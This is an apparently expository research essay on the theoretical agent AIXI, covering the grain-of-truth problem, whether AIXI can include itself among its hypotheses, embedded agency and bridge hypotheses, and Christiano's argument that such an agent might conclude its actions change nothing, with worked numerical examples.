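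Adding every environment that contains an AIXI to the class, which is the natural fix, would recreate the problem for a new agent built on the larger mixture. The new agent could learn to predict the old AIXI, but it would be harder to compute than the old AIXI, so the enlarged class would not include environments that contain the new agent. If two new agents played each other, neither would have the other among its hypotheses.

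Enlarging the hypothesis classes cannot solve the problem for agents that choose deterministically. Suppose two Bayesian agents with any hypothesis classes play matching pennies, each looking one step ahead, and each gives its true environment a weight of $2^{-10}$. When an agent loses a round, its true environment had predicted that the other coin would win. The agent still chose the losing coin, so the hypotheses that predicted a win for that coin must have had a combined weight of at least $2^{-10}$. The loss falsifies them. The total weight is at most 1 at the start and never falls below $2^{-10}$, because the true environment is never falsified, so an agent can lose at most 1,023 times. But one agent loses every round, so by round 2,047 one of them must have lost at least 1,024 times, which contradicts that limit. Smaller positive weights only delay the contradiction, so at least one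 of the agents must have given its true environment zero weight.

This count holds regardless of what either agent can compute, but only if the players don't randomise. If player 2 really tossed its coin, the true environment would give each reward a probability of 1/2, and losing half the time would not be evidence against that environment.

### The grain of truth

Game theorists encountered this problem before AIXI existed. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows his own payoffs, sees every action, and starts with a prior over each other player's strategy. He always plays a best response to his current beliefs.

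Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the simplest case, a grain of truth means that each player's prior gives some positive weight to the strategies the others are actually using. Under this condition, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is almost surely a time after which the play closely resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which each player's expected payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best they could get against the others. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or experiment on purpose.

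The condition is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because the strategies in use are themselves best responses to beliefs. A class of strategies $\mathcal{P}$ therefore has to be closed in a particular way. Wyeth and colleagues require, for every player $i$ and every choice of the other players' strategies from $\mathcal{P}$,

$$\sigma_i \ll \xi_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi^*_{\xi_i} \in \mathcal{P}.$$

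Here $\sigma_i$ is player $i$'s actual environment, made up of the game and the other players, and $\xi_i$ is what the player believes about it. The symbol $\ll$ means that any event with probability zero under $\xi_i$ also has probability zero under $\sigma_i$, which is guaranteed if $\xi_i$ gives $\sigma_i$ positive weight. The right-hand condition is that some best response to those beliefs, $\pi^*_{\xi_i}$, is also in $\mathcal{P}$. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large and interesting class for which both conditions hold.

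Some small classes of strategies contain a best response to every prior over the class. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, let $g_t$ be the strategy that cooperates until time $t$ or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class of all the $g_t$, including the one that never defects first, has this property. Whatever prior a player has over the class, his best response is to cooperate until he thinks the opponent is about to defect, and then defect forever, which is also one of the $g_t$.

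Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this fails once the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. A patient player who has defected and met with retaliation may now cooperate again, hoping that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will cooperate in return. No $g_t$ would cooperate at that point, and neither would tit-for-tat, which answers a defection with a defection, so the best response is outside the class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

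Admitting every possible strategy would not solve the problem. An infinite game has uncountably many strategies, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them, so almost all would get probability zero.

AIXI faces a harder version of the problem, because nobody tells it which game it is playing or that it has opponents. Leike and colleagues note that in an unknown game even a grain of truth may not be enough. If one wrong action can cause a permanent loss, a Bayesian agent may forever avoid an action that it wrongly expects to cause such a loss, and so never discover its mistake. It can therefore predict the results of the actions it takes quite accurately and still be wrong about those it never tries.

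### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Several theorems suggested that no rich class could contain a grain of truth. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, in many repeated games, four reasonable-looking requirements cannot all hold: the players learn to predict each other; their class of strategies stays the same under simple changes such as renaming the actions; for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the random one plays with appreciable probability; and each player always has a nearly best response within the class. In matching pennies, renaming the actions turns a strategy that always matches a given opponent into one that never does, so a class closed under renaming contains the strategies needed for a diagonal argument.

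Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, set aside the question of which class to use. Their players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues explain the argument using matching pennies, with a small random number from a continuous range added to the payoffs.

In the unperturbed game, a rational player is willing to randomise only if he thinks the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. Suppose the perturbation raises player 1's payoff for matching on heads to 1.003. He is now indifferent only if he thinks the other coin has a probability of exactly 1/2.003, or about 0.49925, of being heads. Otherwise he strictly prefers one side. The perturbation could have been any of a continuum of numbers, so the chance that his belief has exactly the required value is zero, and he does not randomise. Neither does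 his opponent, for the same reason. They can't both predict each other's deterministic choices, because each would then choose the side that wins, and only one of them can win.

Instead, prediction creates a feedback loop. A player who predicts his opponent's next move will often change his own behaviour. The opponent may notice and change his behaviour too, which makes the original prediction wrong. Foster and Young show that some positive fraction of the time, the predicted probability of an action differs substantially from the real one. According to their working paper, this holds for players "no matter what learning rule they use".

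This theorem matters for AIXI because it does not depend on computability. The players are perfectly rational and could be hypercomputers. The theorem does not prove that the grain-of-truth problem is unsolvable, because the argument requires payoffs that can vary over a continuum and players who are almost never exactly indifferent. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the argument with a countable class and an oracle whose randomisation can make two actions exactly equal in value.

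### The same gap at every level

AIXI's incomputability is one case of a mismatch that recurs however much computing power we allow. Suppose we give every program access to an oracle $A$, which might solve the halting problem or something much harder. Assume $A$ always gives the same answer to the same question. The class of hypotheses then grows to include everything a program can approximate from below using $A$, and we can form the universal mixture over it as before.

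Kusum points out that the new mixture's forecasts are limit computable, but not computable, for a program that can consult $A$. The diagonal proof still shows that they are not computable, because it does not assume that programs run without access to $A$.

A stronger oracle, the Turing jump $A'$, solves the halting problem for programs that consult $A$. A program that consults $A'$ can compute the forecasts of the predictor over the old class. But if we let an agent with $A'$ also consider hypotheses that use $A'$, the mixture over that class has forecasts that $A'$ cannot compute. The same happens with each further jump, which lets us simulate the previous agent but not an agent that considers hypotheses using the new oracle.

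We could give the agent $A'$ but keep its hypotheses restricted to those that use $A$. The agent could then run, but it still couldn't consider a world containing another agent with its own abilities.

### Agents with limited computing power

It might seem that the trouble comes from dealing in infinities, and that a bounded agent could include itself. The simplest bounded version of Solomonoff induction keeps only the hypotheses that are short and fast. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines it for environments as

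$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\rho\,:\;\ell(\rho) \leq l,\; t(\rho) \leq t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\, \rho(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n}),$$

where $\rho$ runs over environments with a program of at most $l$ bits that needs at most time $t$. This mixture is computable, but to compute it we have to run up to about $2^l$ hypotheses, each for time $t$. With $l = 20$ and $t$ equal to one second, that takes around twelve days on a single processor. An environment that contained such an agent, and simulated it step by step, would need twelve days to produce a percept, and the agent only considers environments that need a second.

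A faster way of computing the same forecasts would not help much. Consider plain sequences again, and suppose that some program could produce the bounded mixture's forecasts within the limits, with a few bits and a little time to spare. We could then add an instruction to print whichever bit the mixture considers less likely. The new program would still fit within the limits, so its weight in the mixture would be at least $2^{-l}$, and the mixture would have to give its output at least that probability. But that probability would at least halve with every bit. For $l = 20$, it would be at most $2^{-21}$ after 21 bits, which contradicts the minimum of $2^{-20}$. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter writes that the best result imaginable would be an agent that runs within time $t$ and is at least as intelligent as every other agent that does. He warns that it may not exist, just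 as no universal probability distribution exists among those computable within time $t$.

AIXItl's candidates are policies, and it is likewise too slow to be one of them. Its program is longer than $l$ bits only when $l$ is small, though critics sometimes leave out that condition. The program consists of a fixed piece of code and the numbers $l$, $t$ and $l_P$, and round numbers take very few bits to write down. If the code took 10,000 bits and $l$ were a million, the program would be far shorter than $l$ bits, although the list of approved policies that it stores could be enormous.

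A small program can still predict a large one by a shortcut. For example, we can know without running it that a search for positive whole numbers with $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ will never find any, because there is a proof. A fast hypothesis might similarly predict some of AIXItl's actions, exactly or roughly, without repeating its calculations. Whether it can depends on the agent and the situation, but the diagonal argument guarantees that no shortcut within the limits reproduces all of the bounded mixture's forecasts. Raising or lowering the limits doesn't put the agent on its own list, because its own computing time rises and falls with them. At $l = 40$ it can consider much more complicated worlds, but with one second for each hypothesis it would need about 35,000 years per step. Lowering $l$ to 5 cuts this to about half a minute, which is still some thirty times longer than any hypothesis on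 its list may take.

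## Does AIXI literally give its own existence probability zero?

The claim that AIXI gives its own existence probability zero can mean at least four things, and they have different answers:

- No hypothesis computes AIXI's policy for every history. This is true, but it only means that the policy is missing from the class. ξ assigns no number to the statement "AIXI exists".
- Histories in which AIXI takes part have probability zero. This is false.
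- No hypothesis contains a machine that behaves like AIXI. This is false if AIXI has a finite lifetime.
- AIXI is wrong to leave itself out. In a computable universe it isn't, because no AIXI exists there.

### Missing from the class

No hypothesis contains a machine that, given any history, always outputs AIXI's next action. If one did, a program could approximate the hypothesis's probabilities from below until it found an output with a probability above 1/2. That output would be AIXI's action, so the program would compute AIXI's policy, which is impossible.

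Probabilities, including zero, are assigned to events, which are sets of possible outcomes. For ξ, the outcomes are sequences of percepts. Once we fix the actions, ξ gives a probability for an event such as "the next ten rewards are all 1". But "AIXI exists" is a statement about what produces the percepts, so ξ doesn't define a probability for it, just as a model that gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6 doesn't define one for the die being ivory. We can't use the actions to define the event either, because ξ doesn't define probabilities for actions, including for "the agent acts as AIXI would".

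We could instead define the probability that AIXI exists as the total weight of all hypotheses that compute its policy. There are none, so the total is zero. This is a fair way to understand Bensinger's remark that AIXI isn't in its own hypothesis space. But it leaves open how well the hypotheses in that space can predict what an AIXI does.

### Finite histories

AIXI never has to divide by zero when it applies Bayes' rule, because ξ gives every finite history a positive probability. For any finite list of percepts, there is a program that consists of a short copying instruction followed by the list, which it prints. If the instruction takes $c$ bits and the percepts take $n$ bits, then ξ gives those percepts a probability of at least $2^{-(n+c)}$, whatever the actions.

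The same is true of $M$, because it dominates the fair-coin model, which gives every string of $n$ bits the probability $2^{-n}$.

AIXI's own choices can't make a history impossible, because ξ takes actions as inputs. AIXI could watch another AIXI play a thousand games, or watch the results of its own moves, and still apply Bayes' rule at every step.

### A machine with a table

A machine can behave like AIXI without computing AIXI's formula. If the lifetime is finite, it can look up each action in a table. (The following count is a derivation from AIXI's definition, not a published result.)

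Suppose there are two actions and two percepts, and the agent lives for three steps. The table needs one entry for the first action, two for the second action (one for each possible first percept), and four for the third action (one for each pair of percepts). It doesn't need separate entries for different past actions, because the table already determines those. That makes

$$1 + 2 + 4 = 7$$

entries of one bit each. Let $c$ be the length of the rest of the program, which reads the table and simulates everything else in the world. The hypothesis then has a weight of at least $2^{-(7+c)}$. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible tables, and the class contains a program for each of them, so it must contain the right one. We don't have to know which one it is.

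With $m$ steps, the table has $2^m - 1$ entries. For twenty steps this is 1,048,575, and the guaranteed weight falls to $2^{-(1{,}048{,}575+c)}$. Even without $c$, that is about $10^{-315{,}653}$. Evidence can still increase this tiny weight because it is not zero.

For example, suppose a longer-lived AIXI watches a machine that follows the three-step table and restarts after every third action. One run uses only three of the seven entries, so $2^4 = 16$ tables still fit what the observer has seen. Four runs with different pairs of percepts reveal all seven entries. If the rest of the world is deterministic, dominance guarantees that the observer gives the higher probability to the wrong outcome at most $7 + c$ times, however often the machine restarts. Seeing every entry of the twenty-step table would take at least 524,288 runs.

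The observer would then predict the machine correctly, though its hypothesis would be about a table. The table also describes every other policy that takes the same seven actions, so no experiment could distinguish those policies from AIXI over a three-step lifetime.

This doesn't conflict with the proof that two AIXIs playing matching pennies forever can't both have their true environment in the class. In a game of $m$ rounds, a hypothesis can list the opponent's coins, which gives it a weight of about $2^{-(m+c)}$. Even if every loss halved the mixture's probability for the history, that weight would allow about $m + c$ losses, which is more than the number of rounds.

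If AIXI's life is infinite, no finite table can cover all of it, but a policy based on a finite table can earn nearly the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider a policy that copies AIXI for the first $k$ steps and then repeats one fixed action forever. Its expected total reward differs from AIXI's by at most the share of the total discount weight after step $k$. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, that share is $0.9^k$, which drops below 1% at $k = 44$. With two possible percepts, the table would have about 17.6 trillion entries. The resulting policy is computable, and in every environment its expected total reward is within 1% of the maximum possible reward from AIXI's.

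### When AIXI follows a short program

A table is the longest description of AIXI's behaviour we could need, and a much shorter one may exist. Some universal machines make AIXI follow a computable policy of our choice, as long as that policy's expected reward doesn't get too close to zero. Leike and Hutter call the resulting weights a dogmatic prior.

To build one, choose any computable policy π, such as "always press the left button", and a small number ε. Then define an environment ν that gives percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

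$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This mixture is still universal because every hypothesis in ξ keeps a positive weight. ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so no percept can change their relative weights.

Suppose ε is 0.01. Then ν has a weight of 1/1.01, or about 0.990, after every history in which the agent has followed π. Deviating earns the agent nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Following π has the same value as it had under the original ξ. If that value is more than 0.01, AIXI follows π.

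AIXI therefore avoids the right button and never finds out whether pressing it would be as bad as it expects. Leike and Hutter also show that for a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal for some universal mixture, at least on the histories it can produce.

In a given environment, this obedience can last forever. Suppose pressing the left button always gives a reward of 1/2. The original ξ learns to predict the value of the policy that the agent follows, so its estimate for π approaches 1/2. The estimate is also never zero, so it has some positive minimum. If we set ε below that minimum, AIXI presses the left button at every step. (This extension to an infinite life is a derivation from the two theorems, not a published result.)

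AIXI's policy is still incomputable under this prior, because the incomputability theorem covers all universal machines. But the policy specifies what AIXI would do after every possible history, including those in which the rewards have stopped, and most of these histories never occur. Another agent that met this AIXI in the high-reward environment would see it always press the left button. A hypothesis of a few dozen bits might describe that behavior perfectly until the rewards stopped.

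### Infinite sequences with probability zero

The zero is literally correct for one event. Suppose we number all finite histories, and a screen displays AIXI's action after history 1, then after history 2, and so on forever. If there are two possible actions, the screen shows an infinite sequence of bits, and $M$ gives this whole sequence probability zero.

The probability $M$ assigns to the first $n$ bits of an infinite sequence never rises as $n$ grows. If its limit is above zero, $M$ gives the whole sequence positive probability. *Degrees of Randomized Computability* (Hölzl and Porter, 2019) calls such a sequence an atom. By a classical theorem of Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro, a sequence has positive probability under the universal mixture if and only if it is computable. This form of the theorem appears in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to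 Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), the translation of Levin's 1971 dissertation.

One direction follows from dominance. If a program generates the sequence, its hypothesis has some positive weight $w$, so $M$ assigns every prefix of the sequence a probability of at least $w$.

*Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (Rumyantsev and Shen, 2013) gives a short proof of the other direction. Suppose, for example, that $M$'s probability for the sequence levels off at 0.3. At some point it must fall below 0.4, and from there we can compute all remaining bits. Adding the correct next bit always gives a string with a probability of at least 0.3, so if we approximate that probability from below, we will eventually see it pass 0.2. The string with the wrong bit can't also pass 0.2, because the two probabilities would then add up to more than 0.4, which is more than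 the string had before either bit was added. We therefore wait until the probability for one of the two strings passes 0.2, print its last bit, and repeat. The program has to contain the starting string, but that string is finite.

AIXI's policy is incomputable, so $M$ assigns probability zero to the infinite display. ξ does too if some program generates the agent's actions while the agent watches the screen.

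Bensinger's remark that no amount of evidence could convince AIXI is accurate for this event, though this is derived from the theorem and is not a published result. After $n$ bits that match AIXI's policy, the probability that the match will continue forever is zero divided by a positive number, which is still zero. If a program controls the screen instead, the probability that the match will continue forever can rise towards 100%. For example, if $M$'s probability for the program's sequence levels off at 0.3 and is 0.4 for the bits so far, the chance that the match continues forever is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. This chance approaches 100% as $M$'s probability for the bits so far falls towards 0.3.

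A human observer would have a similar difficulty, because nobody can watch an infinite display, and any finite part of it could have come from an ordinary program.

### Universes without an AIXI

Whether AIXI is wrong to rule out such a display depends on physics. If the universe runs on computable, deterministic laws, everything a machine in it does is computable. No such machine can follow AIXI's policy after every history, so AIXI is right to leave itself out.

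Even if physics involves chance, that doesn't help a machine produce one particular incomputable sequence. Hölzl and Porter cite a related theorem by Gerald Sacks, which says that if a program with an infinite supply of random bits can compute some fixed sequence with positive probability, then the sequence is computable without them. So if we fix the universal machine and the tie-breaking rule, a universe with computable laws and random events produces AIXI's policy with probability zero.

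If many actions tie and no fixed rule breaks the ties, there may be infinitely many optimal policies, and we also have to rule out that a machine could produce one by chance. Chance does help when any member of a large set will do. For example, Levin notes that a machine with a random number generator can produce an incomputable sequence, which no deterministic machine can do.

A machine that tosses coins can't have a positive probability of producing an optimal policy. The argument for this is a derivation, not a published result, and is simplest with two actions. Suppose the probability were positive. By Lebesgue's density theorem, a standard theorem of measure theory, it would exceed 0.9 after some finite run of tosses. We could then write a program that contains those tosses and, for any history, simulates the machine with all possible further tosses, adding up the probability of each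 action. The program chooses the first action whose total passes 0.4. At least one action eventually does, because the machine answers with a probability above 0.9 and there are only two actions. That action must be optimal, because the machine makes mistakes with a probability below 0.1. The program would therefore compute an optimal policy, which is impossible.

In a computable universe, with or without chance, the true probability of finding a machine that follows AIXI's policy after every history is therefore zero. An AIXI that acts on such a universe would have to be outside it. AIXI's lack of a hypothesis that computes its own policy is an error only if the universe contains hypercomputers, because then an AIXI could exist in it.

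### Predicting without the right hypothesis

Even where the omission is an error, it may not lead to bad predictions. A hypothesis can be right and still give every possible outcome probability zero. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million, and any particular infinite sequence a probability of zero. If we toss the coin forever, one of those infinite sequences will occur, and "the coin is fair" will still be the right model.

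With probability 1, the sequence is also incomputable, as Rumyantsev and Shen point out. $M$ therefore gives the whole sequence probability zero too, but it can still learn that the coin is fair. Levin and Schnorr proved, as Hölzl and Porter state, that if a sequence passes every computable test of randomness, the coin model's probability always stays above some fixed fraction of $M$'s. A sequence of fair tosses passes all these tests with probability 1. The coin model's weight after $n$ tosses is its prior weight times the ratio of its probability to $M$'s, so the weight never approaches zero.

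Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits the expected number of bad forecasts $M$ makes. If the coin model takes 10 bits to describe, the expected sum of squared errors is at most $10 \ln 2$, or about 6.9. Each toss for which $M$'s probability of heads is below 0.4 or above 0.6 adds at least 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of such tosses in the whole infinite sequence is less than 700.

In this example the true model is in the class, but in the next three it is not, which makes them closer to AIXI's situation. The calculations are derived from dominance and are not published results.

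**A coin with an incomputable bias.** Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability θ, and that no program can compute the number θ. No program can generate the right probabilities, so the true model has zero weight. But the class contains Laplace's rule, which says that after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of another head is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Laplace's rule gives a sequence of $n$ tosses with $k$ heads the probability

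$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}} .$$

There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such sequences, all equally likely under the true model, so it gives each one a probability of at most $1/\binom{n}{k}$. So if Laplace's rule has weight $w$, $M$'s probability for the actual tosses is at least $w/(n+1)$ times the true one. With $w = 2^{-20}$ and a million tosses, the probability assigned by someone who knows θ is at most about $2^{40}$ times $M$'s. That factor is equivalent to only 40 extra guesses between two equally likely options over the million tosses.

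With one specially built universal machine, AIXI chooses the action β exactly when a given program halts. Suppose a hypercomputer runs this AIXI and a screen shows its choices for programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The infinite sequence of choices solves the halting problem, so it is incomputable and $M$ gives it probability zero. However, if we know how many of the first million programs halt, we can find out which ones do by running them all in parallel until that many have halted.

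A program can therefore print the first million bits if it contains two numbers, the length of the list and the count of halting programs. The length takes 42 bits, including a marker for where it ends, and the count takes 20. The whole program has $62 + c$ bits, where $c$ is the number of bits for the instructions, so $M$ gives the wrong bit the higher probability for at most $62 + c$ of the million bits. For a billion bits, the limit is $92 + c$. $M$'s probability for the display falls to zero, but so slowly that an observer could treat this AIXI as almost perfectly predictable.

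**A casino that uses the forecasts.** The hardest case is the casino that looks up the probabilities of two outcomes under ξ and always produces the less likely one. Here too, ξ's class contains the fair-coin model. If that model has a weight of $2^{-10}$, dominance requires

$$\xi(\text{first } n \text{ outcomes}) \;\geq\; 2^{-10} \cdot 2^{-n} .$$

ξ gave every actual outcome a probability of at most 1/2. If $k$ of them had a probability below 0.4, the left side would be at most $2^{-n} \cdot 0.8^k$, so $k$ can't exceed 31. In all other rounds, ξ gives the actual outcome a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. It treats the incomputable casino as noise, and its uncertainty is reasonable, but a gambler who always bet on the outcome to which ξ gives the higher probability would lose every round.

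Treating the incomputable part of the world as noise also works less well when there is something else to learn. In the earlier sequence, every even bit copies the bit before it and the odd bits follow no computable rule. One hypothesis treats the odd bits as coin tosses and copies them at the even positions. If this hypothesis has weight $2^{-10}$, then $M$'s probability for $n$ pairs of bits is at least $2^{-10} \cdot 2^{-n}$. If $M$ also does no better than a coin on the odd bits, it can make at most ten errors on the even ones.

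However, $M$ may do better than a coin on the odd bits, as it does with the halting problem. Each factor of 2 it gains there allows another error on the even bits without violating dominance. In the example by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, $M$ never learns the copying rule, so its advantage over the coin on the odd bits must grow without limit. Dominance limits how badly $M$ can predict the sequence as a whole, but $M$ can still do badly on the part that a simple program would get right.

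## Can AIXI learn that a machine in its world computes its actions?

A program can reproduce the policy of any computable approximation of AIXI, so one of the agent's hypotheses could contain a working copy of the agent, if the copy fits within the agent's limits. But even this hypothesis can't express that the copy is the agent, because every environment takes the agent's actions as an input, as the double bar in $\nu(e \,\|\, a)$ denotes.

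Suppose a computer in the world runs the agent, and let $c_t$ be the action that the computer outputs at step $t$. In every history that actually occurs, $c_t$ equals $a_t$. A hypothesis can't include this as a constraint, because an environment has to return percepts for every sequence of actions, including those in which $a_t$ differs from $c_t$. It can't make those sequences unlikely either, since it assigns no probabilities to actions. Its program might move a robot's arm according to $a_t$ and discard the computer's output, or follow $c_t$ and discard $a_t$, or do something bizarre whenever the two differ. Since they never differ in practice, observations can't distinguish between these programs, and the programs' relative weights depend only on their lengths.

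*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles facing agents that are part of their environment, similarly argues that such agents have to optimise an environment that is not of type "function", meaning that it doesn't take the agent's action as an input.

### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger therefore blames AIXI's Cartesian boundary with its environment, not its incomputability. He grants that AIXItl could learn a lot about its own body. It might discover its camera and computer from its shadow, the dent it leaves in a wall, or a filing cabinet full of AIXI specifications. A scanner could even read its transistors and add the results to its percepts. Bensinger argues that the agent would still treat these readings as more data to predict. It might know everything about its memory chips and still assume that damage to them would leave its memories intact.

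He thinks the agent needs bridge hypotheses, which link physical states of the world to the agent's own perceptions and computations. His *Building Phenomenological Bridges* gives the example of an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees fields of colour and believes the world is a grid of tiles that change by fixed local laws. The laws describe only tiles, so Cai can't predict what colour it will see without a further rule, such as "when this tile is in state 3, I see yellow". Two hypotheses could agree about the whole grid and differ only in this rule.

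AIXI's definition says that the percept at step $t$ is whatever the program prints at step $t$, and this rule is AIXI's only bridge between a program and its percepts. A program can still simulate a whole world and then select which part of it to print, so AIXI can learn which camera its images come from.

AIXI can also learn about some kinds of damage. An anonymous AIXI researcher, whose comments Bensinger published, pointed out that if a change to the chip gives one action the effect of another, the result is another computable environment. AIXI can represent any computable change to what its actions do, but not a change to how it chooses them.

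Running AIXI on an impossibly powerful computer would not remove this limit. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, also separates this limit from the fact that nobody can run AIXI, since it allows solutions that can't be run either.

### Scoring an agent inside its world

Nate Soares, also at MIRI, tried to work out what a theory without the boundary would have to define. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, starts by restating Solomonoff's problem as a scoring rule for a predictor $A$:

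$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\ell(M)}\, S_M(A)$$

Here $M$ runs over all programs, $\ell(M)$ is a program's length, and $S_M(A)$ is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities $A$ gave to the bits $M$ printed. Solomonoff induction solves this problem, but one can state it without mentioning the solution. Soares wants a similar score for an agent computed by its own environment, and he calls this the problem of naturalized induction.

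Each part of the formula then becomes unclear. The sum should presumably include only worlds that contain $A$, but nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. We also don't know whether an agent should score better for building a new sensor or for making its surroundings easier to predict, or how to score it at all if the world can alter the agent's internals. The weights should favour simple worlds, but we don't know which worlds are possible, since present-day physics may be wrong.

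Soares also makes a version of the zero-probability claim. He notes that a bounded inductor is slower than any program it considers, so it "would assign zero probability to its own existence". This would happen even to an agent that only predicts and never acts. He concludes that an agent inside its world has to reason about environments it can't compute.

He uses the Heating Up game to illustrate the problem of acting. An agent faces a box of prizes. Action P takes one prize, and action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but working out how to perform X requires an enormous calculation. A thermometer in the box detects heat from the agent's computer and destroys the prizes if the agent computes too much.

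This doesn't fit AIXI's framework. Suppose two agents both output X, but one works out the answer by brute force and overheats, while the other finds a shortcut and stays cool. Only the cool one should get the prizes, but an environment $\nu(e \,\|\, a)$ has to give both the same chance of winning because their actions are identical.

For a particular computable agent, we could write an environment that simulates the agent's calculations and predicts the heat. But the environment would also have to specify how hot the agent would have become if it had chosen X, when its program in fact outputs P. Soares asks what this could mean in a deterministic world, where the program could not have output anything else. This question doesn't arise for AIXI, because it can run every hypothesis on any action.

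### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an agent like AIXI might well discover the computer that runs it, and that the discovery would ruin its decisions. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, he imagines the computer inside an indestructible box, with one wire for percepts and another for actions. The universe, including the box, follows simple laws that the agent can infer. He assumes for the sake of argument that the agent can perform perfect Solomonoff induction.

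Two models then explain everything it sees:

- In the control model, the agent's actions set the voltage on the output wire, and everything else follows the laws of physics.
- In the physics model, everything follows the laws of physics, including the computer and the output wire, and the program ignores the actions it receives as input.

The physics model also predicts the right voltages, because its simulated computer produces the same actions as the agent. Both models therefore fit the history perfectly and differ only in their predictions for actions the agent doesn't take. But the control model needs extra code to find the output wire and override its voltage. Christiano assumes that this code takes 10,000 bits, a figure he thinks favors the control model. The physics model then has $2^{10{,}000}$ (about $10^{3{,}010}$) times the weight of the control model, so the agent becomes practically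 certain that its actions change nothing.

Christiano accepts that the physics model has no influence on the agent's choice, since it predicts the same rewards whatever the agent does. The choice might then depend on the control model, and the agent would behave sensibly. He thinks this unlikely because of a third type of model, which adds a silly exception to the physics model. In this password model, the agent's actions have no effect unless it outputs a particular string of 19 bits, which brings a huge reward. If the exception takes 50 bits to write, the password model has $2^{9{,}950}$ times the weight of the control model. The agent would try the password, fail to get the reward, and move on to the next password.

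No real computer can perform perfect Solomonoff induction, so Christiano also considers whether an approximation would avoid the problem. The agent can easily check that the control model gives the right voltages on the output wire, because it knows its own actions. To check the physics model, it would have to simulate its own computer, and it has time to simulate only a few steps. If each unchecked bit halved the physics model's probability, the control model would overtake it after about 10,000 bits.

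Christiano doubts that this would save the agent. A sensible method of inference would give some fixed probability to the physics model being exactly right, instead of repeatedly halving that probability. The agent might also observe its own hardware and see the signals that determine the voltage before they reach the wire. The control model would then lose most of its advantage, since it can't explain why those signals always match the agent's action.

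### Testing the argument with a lamp

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author, gives two replies in the comments on *AIXI and Existential Despair*. He points out that AIXI's hypotheses receive the actions as input, so they don't have to explain them. Copying an action onto the output wire should then be simpler than working it out by simulating a computer. He also expects worlds in which actions make no difference to cancel out when AIXI compares its options, because they add the same amount to the value of each action.

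We can test both replies on a small example with invented program lengths. An agent that looks one step ahead can switch a lamp on (action 1) or off (action 0). It receives a reward of 1/2 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. A computer connected to the lamp runs the agent. The table gives the number of bits each model adds to a description of the rest of the world.

| Model | Added to a description of the room | Added to a description of the whole universe |
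|---|---|---|
| Control: the lamp follows the agent's action | 20 | 300 |
| Physics: the lamp follows the simulated computer | 300 | 0 |

The description of the room lists the lamp but not the computer, so the physics model has to add a computer and its software, while the control model only has to copy its input to the lamp. The control model therefore has $2^{280}$ times the weight of the physics model, as Wyeth's reply suggests.

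The description of the universe starts from the laws of physics, which already produce the computer and the lamp. Neither model needs extra code to specify the actions themselves, but the control model needs code to locate one cable in the universe and replace its signal with those actions. The physics model now has $2^{300}$ times the weight, as Christiano argues.

Which description is shorter depends on what the agent has seen. If it has only watched a lamp, a description of the room is enough. If it has watched years of news footage, a program that derives the footage from simple laws may be shorter than one that lists it all. The agent could therefore start with the control model and later switch to the physics model.

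Suppose it has switched. The physics model predicts the same reward for both actions, so its contribution cancels when AIXI compares them, as Wyeth expects. The control model has only $2^{-300}$ of the physics model's weight, but it predicts more reward for action 1, and no other model predicts more for action 0. AIXI compares exact values, so even this difference is enough to make it turn the lamp on.

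One commenter objected that the physics model could never run, because it would have to simulate an agent that is running the physics model, and so on forever. In this case, the physics model can avoid the regress by repeating the agent's comparison but leaving itself out, because it never affects which action the agent chooses.

The password models are harder to dismiss. Another commenter suggested that they cancel too, since for every model that adds a reward after some output there is one that subtracts it. For example, suppose a 40-bit exception to the physics model raises the agent's reward by 1/2 if it chooses action 0 at step 50, and another exception does the same for action 1. If both take exactly 40 bits, they cancel and the agent turns the lamp on.

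If the rival takes 41 bits, the remaining advantage for action 0 is $2^{259}$ times the control model's advantage for action 1, and the agent turns the lamp off. These lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, and neither Christiano nor Wyeth proves that the exceptions balance or that they don't. Wyeth's reply therefore answers the claim that the agent would stop caring what it does, but not the claim that it would behave erratically.

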